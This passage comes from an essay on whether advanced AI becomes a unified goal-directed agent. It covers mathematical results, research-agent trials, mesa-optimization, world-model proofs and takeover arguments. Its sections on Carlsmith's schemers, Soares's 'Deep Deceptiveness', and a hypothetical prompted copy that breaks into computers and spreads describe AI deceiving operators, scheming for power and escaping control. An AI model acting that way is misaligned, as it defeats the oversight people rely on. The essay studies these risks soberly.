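The choice of problems may explain part of the success. In August, OpenAI didn't say which problems its model had failed to solve. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, reproduced about half the results within a day using a model that was already public. In *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*, Marcus took this as a sign that OpenAI's real advance might have been finding problems that suit this kind of work. But Alpöge had the advantage of knowing that each problem had a solution within reach.

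The October results are harder to classify. The best known concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros in question have real part ½. The new proof shows that none has a real part above 7/8, whereas earlier results had excluded only an ever-thinner sliver. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a strong result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues report that the paper contains a new sieve (a tool for counting numbers with certain properties), but that its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible. If this account holds up, the largest pieces were familiar and the model connected them.

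The best candidate for a new idea is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are too hard to approximate even slightly better than a standard method does. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture for as long as he has known her. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a way of writing information so that a quick test can detect errors. The code is neither of the two she would have expected.

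Her messages date from the evening of the release, when hardly anyone seemed to have understood any of the proofs. Specialists may yet find an earlier paper with a similar code, as they did for the August results. They may also find that the code is a long recursive arrangement of ordinary operations, which would make it a recombination at a finer scale. But the field's experts had failed to find this structure for decades, so it is much more than a retrieved technique. The result also contrasts with the controlled tests, in which much smaller models scored near zero on problems that needed a new kind of solution.

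Another proof from the release settles whether any algorithm can tell which polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients have solutions in fractions. Mathematicians had long hoped to settle this by defining the whole numbers within the fractions in a particular way, but nobody could. The model's proof avoids that step and builds instead on two of its own new results from the same release, so it fails if either is wrong.

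All these tasks come with a precise statement to prove or disprove. According to Marcus, the mathematician Terence Tao distinguished in July between solving open problems and building theory, which includes deciding which concepts and questions are worth having. As of August, Marcus saw no evidence that Astra could build theory. Proving hundreds of given statements doesn't show whether it can.

### Research without a precise question

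Machine learning research often starts from a vague question, and part of the work is deciding what would answer it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do this, using the research questions of two papers that their authors had submitted to a major conference but not yet published. One was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how a model that makes predictions from tables could detect that its data had changed. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the resulting papers as conference reviewers would.

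The agents handled all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only for logistics, such as fixing a bug in the agents' software, extending the deadline and asking for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

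Both papers were nevertheless clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first ideas were sensible and resembled the original authors' ideas, but the agents dropped them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent tried a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would.

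The agents also had AI reviewers, whose criticisms overlapped with those of the human experts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half the model budget unspent, whereas Astra's failed attempts on the Erdős problems used all of theirs. This is probably because Lean rejects an incomplete proof and identifies the faulty step, while an author who receives a critical review still has to decide what to change and whether to start again.

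The engineering is good evidence of recombination in new situations, since each project needed a long sequence of familiar operations that nobody had specified. The failures were in choosing what to attempt and when to abandon it. Two projects are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared. More capable models have come out since.

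### How much searching lies behind a solution

None of these results shows that recombination can work without search. Leech and colleagues estimate that each October result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. Even 1 million tokens is as much text as several long novels, enough for a great many abandoned attempts. OpenAI published summaries of the model's work for only ten of the groups of results, so outsiders mostly can't see what it tried. Token use this low does rule out, at least for a typical result, the very large groups of cooperating agents that OpenAI has used elsewhere.

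Astra scored 96.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning setting at "none". That run cost about $23,500, compared with $17,300 at the maximum setting, so the model was evidently still doing a great deal of computation. The result therefore doesn't settle whether the tasks require goal-directed search.

Sometimes the search is visible. Astra's notes on the games recorded where objects were, what each control did, and sequences of moves it had not yet made. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs, and what it did in one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, was search over world states in the full sense. It first wrote a program to find routes, then added the rules for combat, then a model of how the patrols moved, and another program to check its predictions against what happened in the game.

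Astra's solution is also recombination. Route-finding and keeping a record of a game's state are both textbook methods. Astra had to supply the rules of this game and a way to fit the parts together. When a task requires a search, a model that has learned to write search programs can produce one by recombining skills it already has.

Finding a mathematical proof is different because it involves searching among arguments, without predicting what will happen in the world. Epoch AI links to the full transcripts of some of Astra's attempts on the Erdős problems, including its reasoning and the code it ran. Researchers could count from these how many approaches Astra tried before one worked, and check whether it recognised the right combination early or found it by elimination.

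## Whether new situations require general-purpose means-ends reasoning

Astra wrote route-finding programs because it was playing in a maze with moving guards. The second step of the argument for unified consequentialists is the much broader claim that any system able to handle enough new situations must have a general ability to start from a goal and work out how to reach it. Some writers defend this claim by considering what hard tasks require, and others by considering the kind of network that training is likely to produce.

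### Choosing means by their ends

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky bases his argument on hard tasks in Arbital's article on consequentialist cognition. He starts with the prediction that an AI built to make paperclips would improve its own intelligence if it could. Anyone who makes this prediction assumes that the AI can forecast what will happen with and without the improvement, expects more paperclips with it, ranks outcomes by their number of paperclips, and acts on that ranking. In Yudkowsky's view, this ability to connect actions with outcomes is also close to what makes an advanced AI useful.

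A process that only repeats what worked in the past, as a Pong-playing network may do, can imitate general-purpose means-ends reasoning while the world stays the same. Natural selection, for example, didn't immediately respond when people began using birth control, but a system that forecast its number of descendants would have.

Yudkowsky therefore doubts that developers can remove consequentialist reasoning from an AI and keep it useful. He argues that people will ask an AI that only answers questions for plans, and that an AI that imitates a human planner must represent the planner's reasoning somewhere inside. The second claim seems too strong, because the chess network trained on Stockfish's estimates reproduces much of Stockfish's performance without necessarily searching. He also worries that optimizing anything hard enough may eventually produce consequentialists, as natural selection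 produced people, but he presents this only as a possibility.

He expects very strong chess programs to make whatever moves win, with no habits that take priority over winning, whereas a weak program might favour pawn moves. Leela's network is a partial counterexample, since it plays very well but still replaced many correct sacrifices with quieter moves. A reader commenting on the article raises a similar doubt, asking whether two superhuman programs could still have recognisable styles.

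Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to one of its online supplements, *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, an AI might cure Alzheimer's just by having better intuitions about drugs than people do, but curing cancer seems more likely to require a deep understanding of human biology. Curing ageing seems to require a system that decides what it needs to learn, designs its own experiments and persists when they fail.

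The concession about Alzheimer's allows that recognition and recombination may solve at least some very hard problems. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested handled the engineering but not the choice of what to pursue, which fits the view that ageing would be different. The agents lacked some ability, but the experiment doesn't show that it was general-purpose search.

The supplement also argues that models already show persistence without anyone training them for it. Its example is o1, which behaved in a driven way in a computer security test although OpenAI had trained it to solve puzzles in general. This is evidence that persistence carries over to new tasks. But trying another approach after a failure is a reusable skill, and a model could apply it to hacking without a general planner.

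*Resources for Chapter 3*, another supplement, defines "wanting" by behaviour, much as the essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* does. The essay also infers from this behaviour what must be inside the system, on the grounds that it is "a little hard to imagine" a system carrying out long plans despite many obstacles without containing strong optimization. This intuition about mechanisms needs support from an account of how training would build them.

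### Why training might build a search

An early account of this kind, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A system's behaviour alone doesn't make it an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the person who designed it did the optimizing. A trained network that runs such a search is called a "mesa-optimizer".

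Suppose good performance requires a certain amount of optimization, measured by how many times a process halves the set of possible policies. Training can do this work in advance by tuning the network's responses, or the network can do it when a task arrives. For noughts and crosses, simple rules are enough, so a search would add nothing. In a varied world, training has to spread its tuning over many tasks, while a search can concentrate on the task at hand. Hubinger and colleagues express this with a simple model:

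optimization per task = (P − f(x)) / N + x

P is the total optimization that training supplies, N is the number of different tasks, x is the optimization that the network's own search contributes to each task, and f(x) is the optimization that training must use to build that search.

For example, suppose P is a million halvings, and building a search uses 100,000 of them but adds 20 halvings to every task. With 1,000 tasks, tuning alone supplies 1,000 halvings per task, while tuning plus a search supplies 900 + 20 = 920, so the search isn't worth building. With 100,000 tasks, tuning alone supplies 10 per task, while tuning plus a search supplies 9 + 20 = 29. The search is worth building above 5,000 tasks. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable simplifications, including the assumption that every task needs a completely different policy.

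They also argue that search is compact. A list of every turn through a long maze takes much more space to store than a general method for finding paths through mazes. If training favours short descriptions, it might produce the general method even from a single maze.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth extended this argument in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022). His example of generality is a colleague who had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and moderate online debates. The colleague did most of these jobs only once and still did them reasonably well. Systems that face such varied tasks in training also need to be general.

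Wentworth then argues that training should favour a few general-purpose parts over many specialised ones, because the general-purpose parts would depend on fewer of the network's adjustable values. When a behaviour depends on fewer values, the rest can vary freely, so more settings of the network produce that behaviour and training is more likely to reach one of them.

A search that accepts any goal is especially efficient because it can call itself on subproblems. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program can use the same procedure with different end points to find routes through intermediate places such as Sacramento or Portland. A search built for a single fixed goal couldn't call itself this way.

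Searching also has to be fast enough to be useful, which usually requires heuristics, and heuristics seem to be specialised. Wentworth answers that there are general ways to produce heuristics, such as ignoring some of a problem's constraints. If we ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest path is a straight line, so a program can use straight-line distance to decide which corridors to explore first. He also argues that heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. Someone with a full diary can start by finding a free hour, whether they are planning a workout, a meeting or a trip to the shops. If the kitchen robot's stove is slow to heat up, switching it on early helps with milk, soup and eggs.

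This second answer also supports the case for recombination. If the same few rules work for many goals, a system that has learned them may need little search to handle a new goal. Wentworth also expects searching systems to store solutions to recurring subproblems, which would give them something like a stock of skills. He sees these solutions as speeding up a general search, but someone who favours recombination could argue that, with enough of them, only a small search remains.

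### What a search costs

Shortly before Wentworth's essay, Ivan Vendrov argued that the usual way of training networks doesn't select for internal search. If computing time were unlimited, the shortest program for a hard task would often be one that tries every option and keeps the best result. But a network's design fixes its number of layers and how much it can calculate and store in one pass. Training selects for the best answers within those limits, and any computation used to examine candidates can't be used to improve a direct response. A large collection of heuristics may therefore outperform a search, even though it takes longer to describe. Vendrov made an exception for tasks such as random mazes, which have few regularities for heuristics to exploit.

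In his comment on Wentworth's essay, he wrote that it had substantially changed his expectations, and he accepted that general ways of producing heuristics are a strong argument for internal search. The two still disagreed about the argument from recursion, which he accepted only for networks that feed their results back through the same layers. Ordinary transformers don't do this in a single pass.

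He still rejected the argument from compactness, because he thought training often favours networks whose adjustable values are small, and these needn't have short descriptions. He also argued that if most of a language model's values were free to vary, the model should be compressible 10 to 100 times, whereas attempts at the time managed only about twofold before performance dropped sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied that having half the values free would already make a large difference, and that the freedom might lie in combinations of values, so that deleting individual values wouldn't be enough to exploit it. He also had preliminary mathematics suggesting that small values and short descriptions are related, but the exchange didn't settle the question.

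Hubinger and colleagues had already accepted part of Vendrov's case. They expected a penalty on running time to discourage internal search, and the ability to store intermediate results to encourage it. Language models that write out their reasoning now have that ability. Each written step goes back through the same layers, so a model can spend far more computation on a hard problem than one pass allows. The recursive harness also lets a model call other models on parts of a problem, which resembles Wentworth's picture quite closely. Vendrov's objection is therefore much weaker for long written reasoning than for single passes. But a model with room to search may not use it. When Gemini had plenty of room to reason about stacking blocks, it often followed a standard method that doesn't require comparing alternatives.

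Chess has provided a partial test of the 2019 argument. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play well without external search would plausibly have to learn something like tree search internally. Such networks now exist, and researchers have found lookahead in one of them, along with heuristics that sometimes override it. So training produced some internal planning, but apparently mixed with a great deal of pattern recognition.

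### The bond trader

Carlsmith would roughly predict a mixture of explicit reasoning and heuristics. He thinks pressure to adapt to many environments favours explicit instrumental reasoning, meaning reasoning about which actions would serve a goal, while pressure to act quickly and efficiently in a limited range of environments favours local heuristics. For example, a trader who has absorbed the right rules of thumb for bonds will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, even though the same rules would work badly for cryptocurrency.

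Every real system has limited computing power and experience, so this trade-off should apply even to very advanced AI. Carlsmith doesn't conclude that such systems could do without means-ends reasoning. People can often do a decent job of an arbitrary new task on the first try, and he expects any AI that matches them across diverse tasks to have a similar ability that it can turn to different ends. But people also reach for a biscuit without deciding to, and follow rules like "honesty is the best policy" without calculating whether honesty will benefit them. So a system can have a general planner and use it for only a small part of what it does.

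The trade-off also makes it important for a system to recognise when its rules no longer apply. A trader who moves from bonds to cryptocurrency should reason more explicitly, but she will do so only if she notices that the market works differently. A system with excellent heuristics and an excellent planner can still fail if a situation looks so familiar that the system never uses the planner.

### What recombination changes

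The simple model assumed that every task needs its own policy, which is false if tasks share skills. Suppose all 100,000 tasks in the earlier example are arrangements of the same ten skills. Training can then divide its million halvings among ten skills instead of 100,000 tasks. Each skill gets 100,000 halvings no matter how many tasks use it, so the variety of tasks doesn't by itself make search necessary.

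Something still has to choose which skills to use and in what order. Narrowing the million possible six-step sequences to one takes about 20 halvings. If training had to store the right sequence separately for each of 100,000 tasks, it would need about two million halvings, twice as many as it provides in this example. These numbers are invented, and tuning a skill isn't really the same kind of work as choosing a sequence. Still, they show why having many skills doesn't settle whether new situations require general-purpose means-ends reasoning.

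A detailed instruction supplies all 20 halvings, so the recipe requires no search. When there is no recipe, rules that hold across many tasks can supply some of the halvings. For example, ignoring skills that make no sense at a given stage can cut the million sequences to 729, which leaves fewer than 10 halvings. Further rules, such as the link between sore throats and warm drinks, might reduce that number to zero on most days, and a small search could handle any that remain.

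A system that recombines skills therefore needs more search when its tasks are less regular. It needs search most when familiar cues trigger the wrong skills, for example when the stove is broken or the guest with the sore throat can't drink milk. Additional rules can cover the exceptions that training included. For other exceptions, the robot has to detect that its usual sequence won't work, and the most general way to do that is to predict the sequence's result.

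Thane Ruthenis argued in a comment on Wentworth's essay that agents in the real world often meet problems for which they couldn't have memorized even a nearly correct response, and that if failure is fatal, this puts direct pressure on them to become general. Wentworth agreed that his essay had missed this. But the pressure favours anything that works in new situations, which could be either search or better rules for combining skills.

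### What competence reveals about a system's knowledge

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) strengthens part of the case against pure heuristics. It proves that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must have learned a model of how its actions change the world. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching several states in order or doing either of two things. Its failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

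The proof infers what an agent knows from the choices it makes. Suppose a carton opens on the first try with some unknown probability. We could offer the robot two goals, at most 20 successes in 50 tries or more than 20. A competent robot will choose the goal it is more likely to achieve. Repeating the choice with numbers other than 20 shows where its preference switches, which reveals roughly how often it should expect the carton to open.

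If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, and n is the largest number of subgoals that the agent can handle in a row, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0, the error is at most 0.10 when n is 51 and 0.05 when n is 201. Agents that pursue longer goals must therefore contain more accurate models. An agent whose goals concern only the next state needs no such model, and the researchers prove that one can learn nothing useful about the probabilities from even a perfect agent of this kind.

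The researchers also tested the idea on agents in a small artificial world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply, but the researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model of the world from agents that did well on average.

This result also applies to a system that recombines skills. If the system succeeds at enough long goals, its policy must contain information about what its actions do. But as Richens and colleagues make clear, the proof doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. An enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and situation would contain the same information, and looking up an entry isn't search. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a system that can handle new goals predicts the consequences of its actions when it acts.

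The proof also assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about its situation and that the world's rules never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their situation, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) assumes good average performance on a family of prediction tasks instead of a guarantee for every goal. What an agent must represent depends on the tasks in the family, so competence at a narrow range of tasks implies only a similarly narrow model.

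An agent needs more knowledge to cope with a changed world than to pursue new goals in the same one. Suppose a light on the stove comes on whenever the plate heats up. To plan in this kitchen, the robot only needs to know that turning the knob produces both. If the bulb fails, it also needs to know that the heat doesn't depend on the light. Richens and Everitt (2024) showed that an agent that can adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned which things cause which. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that face many worlds with different hidden rules and have to infer from experience which world they are in. Such an agent must keep any model of its current world in memory, because its input doesn't describe the rules directly.

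### A dispute partly about a word

Some of the disagreement remains because people mean different things by "search". Vendrov meant a process that examines multiple candidates and returns the best. Hubinger and colleagues also define search by what happens inside the system. Wentworth defines general-purpose search only by its result, a plan for whatever goal it receives. People can judge whether such a search works by evaluating the plan's consequences, but the search process needn't evaluate them.

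By Wentworth's definition, a system that could recombine skills into a working plan for any goal in a wide class would be a general-purpose search, even if it never compared two plans. This definition makes the claim that broad competence requires general-purpose search close to true by definition. The essay on long-horizon tasks likewise calls the connection it claims between long-term success and wanting "almost tautological".

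Two commenters on Wentworth's essay objected to this use of the word "search". One suggested "general-purpose planning" instead. The other, Oliver Sourbut, thought the definition was too broad because it seems to include formulas that calculate the best answer directly, such as the standard method for fitting a straight line to data. He would call such formulas powerful heuristics and reserve "search" for processes that weigh proposals, even if they accept the first one.

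The choice of word matters for conclusions about a system's structure. Wentworth thinks trained systems are fairly likely to contain a reusable search module that takes an explicit objective, and he hopes developers could make such a system safe by giving the module a different objective. But a system that meets his definition through thousands of interacting heuristics might have no such module. Evidence of broad competence is therefore not enough to support his expectation, which depends on the argument from compactness that Vendrov rejects.

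The remaining question is an empirical one about breadth. The supplement *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* points out that generality comes in degrees. The chess computer Deep Blue could steer a chess game towards a win but couldn't drive to a shop for milk. Of the systems described so far, the robot with stored predictions can pursue only goals built from the features it tracks. Gemini 3.1 Pro can handle a far wider class of planning problems, but all the ones it solved came with complete rules and a precise goal.

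Researchers could measure breadth by keeping a system's skills fixed and widening the range of goals until it begins to fail. Nathan Helm-Burger, another commenter on Wentworth's essay, proposed testing whether a system can produce new heuristics for the problem it is working on. He expects a system that can do this to generalize far better than one that keeps reusing the few heuristics it has found. If a system that recombines learned skills passed such a test over a very wide range of goals, researchers would have little practical reason to deny that it can do general means-ends reasoning.

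A search that accepts any goal wouldn't by itself make a system a unified consequentialist, because something else has to supply the goal, whether a user's request or a lasting preference inside the system.

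## Whether a system built from parts behaves as one agent

A kitchen robot that plans a dinner by reasoning from means to ends might reason this way about everything it does, always for the same purpose. It might instead take on a new purpose in each house and do most of its work by habit.

### Getting round obstacles and keeping one end

*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay that questions two well-known accounts of how AI might seize power, starts with a laboratory rat. When a note sounds, the rat walks three steps to a lever and pushes it. If the experimenter moves the rat six steps away, it might walk three steps and paw the air, or walk six steps and push the lever. To expect six steps is to predict the rat's behaviour from its goal, not just from the movements it has practised.

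That prediction relies on two properties. Behavioural flexibility is the ability to get round obstacles to some end. Internal coherence means that the parts of a system all work towards the same end, at least within some range of situations. An ant infected with a certain parasite lacks coherence over a day. It forages and mates like other ants, but every night it climbs to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal may eat it and so complete the parasite's life cycle. A cactus is coherent because its spines help it survive, but inflexible because it keeps growing them even in a greenhouse. A system that overcame every obstacle while its ends kept changing would be flexible but incoherent.

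According to the essay, developers will probably build AI with both properties, because people want an assistant that works towards the goal given in the prompt and copes when a piece of code fails. But the takeover stories depend on two further assumptions. The Preference Assumption is that training, by default, gives a system preferences that stay the same across training episodes and concern outcomes beyond the current one. The Planning Assumption is that the system chooses its actions mainly because it predicts they will satisfy those preferences. Together, these assumptions amount to the claim that training produces a unified consequentialist.

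The essay argues that competence at many tasks supports only the weaker of these claims:

- For every task, there is some outcome that the system pursues.
- There is some outcome that the system pursues in every task.

A system may pursue some goal in every task without pursuing the same goal in all of them. For example, an assistant might set reminders to get someone to a meeting next Thursday, and on another occasion investigate a scientific question. Both jobs require planning, and the meeting takes place well after the conversation ends. But each goal comes from the prompt, and doing both jobs well doesn't require a further goal that they both serve.

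According to the essay, something must stay the same across tasks for the assistant to be reliably helpful, but it needn't be a preference for some state of the world. It can be a stable standard for choosing actions, such as doing what the user asks without causing harm. The essay's comparison is a sprinter who wants a gold medal but wouldn't poison the other runners even if she could get away with it. Her wish for the medal depends on what winning it would show about her.

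Defenders of unity often reply that temporary goals don't stay temporary. A system with a goal has a reason to keep that goal from being changed, since it is more likely to achieve the goal if it continues to pursue it. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* agrees that the system has this reason but denies that it is decisive. Someone who wants money has some reason to rob a badly guarded bank, but she will do it only if robbery is the best option given everything she values. An assistant that wants to arrange a meeting only because the user asked for it has little reason to protect that goal once the user cancels.

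### Clean and messy goals

A system with lasting goals may not store them in any one place. Carlsmith calls goal-directedness "clean" when one part of the system holds the goal and a separate part, which includes the system's knowledge of the world and its ability to plan, pursues whatever goal is stored there. The reusable search module that Wentworth expects would fit this description. Goal-directedness is "messy" when it comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, each triggered by particular situations, so that it is hard to tell which parts are goals and which are beliefs or skills. Carlsmith says he isn't fully clear about the distinction, but he treats it as a matter of degree and places humans somewhere in the middle.

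Whether a system is clean or messy affects how easily training could turn it from harmless into a schemer. A small adjustment could replace a clean system's goal, and the rest of the system would work just as well for the new one. To turn a messy system into a schemer, training might have to change many habits, tastes and patterns of attention together.

It also affects how well a schemer would do its job. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for work on a factory farm. Bob is an animal rights advocate who wants the wages to donate to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or money but loves the tasks themselves. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion gets in the way however hard he tries. If an AI's values and abilities are mixed in this way, one that only pretends to care about its work might do it slightly worse, and training would tend to select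 against it. Carlsmith doesn't treat this as settled, since spies, and hedge fund managers who give their pay away, can be very good at jobs they do for other reasons.

Carlsmith suggests that scheming takes more goal-directedness than the training tasks do. The clearest example is AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. It adapts to many situations in ways that lead to winning, but it is brittle in other ways. Winning doesn't require it to calculate, as a schemer would, that good play will bring it power after training. Carlsmith thinks the same may be true of assistants and AI scientists, though their work needs far more general planning than a game does. The difference between the goal-directedness needed for the work and that needed for scheming presumably shrinks as the work gets longer and involves more reasoning about people and institutions.

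### The case for separate parts

A very capable system might not be an agent. *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report by the engineer Eric Drexler, describes advanced AI as a collection of services. Each does a bounded task, such as translating a text or checking a design, and some develop new services. Together, they could do anything a single general agent could, without any one goal governing the whole collection. Harnesses that divide work among many model calls are a small-scale version of this. But something has to decide which services to use and in what order. If one component makes all those decisions over a long project, it might act as a single agent even though the services don't.

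Katja Grace, who studies the likely effects of advanced AI, accepts in her 2022 essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that companies have reasons to build systems that are goal-directed in some sense. She doubts that this is the sense required by the argument that AI will cause a catastrophe, since a system can be very useful without trying to bring the whole world into one preferred state.

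Grace also questions whether a system will become unified by fixing its own inconsistencies, since fixing them one at a time needn't lead to a single ranking. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. These preferences run in a circle, so someone could charge it for a series of trades that ends with the fruit it started with. If the system notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences still run in a circle, because it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas, oranges and pears equally, and prefers pears to apples.

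Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, describes how separate values might form. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those where it earlier led to reward. A child who has often enjoyed juice may develop a juice shard, which steers behaviour when juice is within reach and has little influence at other times. On this view, an agent is something like a coalition of shards, whose members can make plans and sometimes compete. The coalition may become unified by settling its conflicts, but it wouldn't start out that way.

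*Social agency* goes further and argues that human planning is itself a set of separate behaviours that people mostly learn from each other. Many people assume instead that reflexes develop into heuristics and heuristics into a general planning algorithm. If the essay is right, a language model trained on human writing might learn to plan a holiday and to plan a legal case as two different skills, with no common planner that could take over the rest of its behaviour.

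In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, the participant who doubts that capable systems need a fixed goal imagines a system that looks ahead when it plays chess but repeats jokes it has heard without considering their effect. He also separates what a system knows from what it uses in its plans. A model running a research project might know how to break into a server and use its processors, but never consider doing so when it runs short of computing power. Even without a rule against theft, the model would leave it out of its plans, because it would have learned to combine the tactics of human researchers in new ways, and theft wouldn't be among those tactics.

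He expects such a system to improve mostly by storing better judgements. A chess program pursues victory much more consistently when its tree search uses accurate learned evaluations of positions than when the same search uses a few crude rules. A system can therefore pursue a goal more consistently without searching more, or searching over more of what it knows.

### How the parts might come to work together

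The other participant in the dialogue thinks that research would break down this separation. Researchers constantly notice that they lack some knowledge, find it, and use it in their plans. A system that had practised this in thousands of settings would have a general habit of expanding what it can plan with. It would be strange if the system never applied that habit to knowledge it already had.

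The two-hop experiments suggest this can happen, since a model answering in one pass often fails to use a fact it knows. Reasoning in writing largely prevents this failure, so the argument is stronger for systems that work through long projects in writing.

The same participant argued that a truly new six-month project would contain more than ten steps that are further from the training data than breaking into a server is, so whatever lets the system take those steps should also let it break into a server. His opponent had no refutation, but neither of them could say exactly how to measure distance from the training data. People's sense of this distance is a poor guide, since robot models have failed at steps that seem short, such as putting a familiar bottle on a familiar stove. Even if a system could break into a server, it might not be inclined to, and the participants agreed that the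 inclination was what mattered.

In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Soares argues that recombination is itself the reason for concern. Some developers hope to train AI not to deceive by penalising deceptive outputs, and perhaps the thoughts that lead to them. Soares replies that deceptiveness isn't a simple property of thoughts. If deceiving its operators would help a system achieve its objectives, that is a fact about the world, and training the system to avoid certain thoughts doesn't change it. Capable systems also learn general ways of thinking, such as looking at a problem from another angle, or restating it in simpler terms and applying the solution to the original. Each is harmless and useful, but a system that combines them well will tend to find whatever serves its objectives, and may eventually find a harmful strategy by a route that no one trained it to avoid.

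Developers can't easily block such routes. They can train a system to avoid openly deceptive thoughts with little loss of capability, because few tasks need them, but training it not to recombine useful ways of thinking would make it far less capable. Soares concludes that good behaviour early in a system's development is weak evidence about how it will behave once it has more abstract methods.

The argument depends on how a system chooses which thinking patterns to combine. There are vastly more combinations than any system will try, and nearly all are unrelated to deception. A system will reliably find the useful deceptive ones only if its selection process responds to whatever would advance its objectives. Soares assumes such a process, which he calls a general engine for exploiting advantageous facts. If learned cues do most of the selecting, harmful combinations should turn up less often,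 mainly where the cues happen to lead to them.

However, Soares writes of the system's "local objectives" and doesn't assume that it has one goal in all contexts. An objective that lasts for a single task is enough to make deception useful during that task. If he is right, showing that a system isn't unified would rule out a long-term plot but not deception within a task. He sees two ways to avoid such deception. Developers could give the system objectives that deception really wouldn't serve, much as poison wouldn't serve the sprinter. Or they could ensure that its ways of thinking never combine to exploit the value of deception, which he thinks would require a deep understanding of the system.

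A temporary goal could also outlast its context by spreading outside the network. A reader commenting on *Two Tales of AI Takeover* imagines a system whose goals depend entirely on its prompt. A page with a typing error happens to give one copy a dangerous goal. That copy then breaks into other computers, starts more copies and gives them the same page. The network still has no lasting goal in its weights, but the copies now have a lasting goal in common because they were all given the same page.

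*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, allows for both unified and divided systems. It treats goals, habits and ways of reasoning as patterns that gain influence when the behaviour they produce is rewarded. Very different mixtures of these patterns can earn equally high reward. A system might reason explicitly about how to get rewarded, behave well as a means to some long-term goal, or contain a jumble of drives and heuristics, each active in its own contexts, that together do just as well. If these all lead to the same behaviour in training, reward doesn't favour any of them, and which one develops would depend on things like which patterns the model started with and which are easier for training to produce.

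### Measuring how consistent models are

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by being erratic. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers vary around that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0, when the model always makes the same mistake, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

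The table shows this calculation for a question with four options, using squared distances between answers. This is one of several versions of the measure in the study, and the researchers report that those they tried gave similar results.

| How the model answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the same wrong option | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Each wrong option a third of the time | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
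| Right 70% of the time, otherwise always the same wrong option | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Right 70% of the time, each wrong option 10% | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Right 95% of the time, otherwise always the same wrong option | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.95 |

The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge and repairing real software. The researchers recorded which tests each attempted repair passed. They also asked models about their own attitudes, such as whether they would accept changes to their training objectives.

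On every kind of task, error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Much of this could reflect difficulty, because models write more about harder questions. The researchers therefore split the answers to the same question at their median length. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones but considerably less consistent. This may be because, on some questions, a long argument can make several options plausible while a short one can do so for only one or two. Length alone doesn't seem to be the cause, because setting models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

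Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample when asked an open-ended question about being disconnected. This variation is hard to reconcile with a fixed preference about its own survival, though what a model writes about itself is weak evidence of how it would act.

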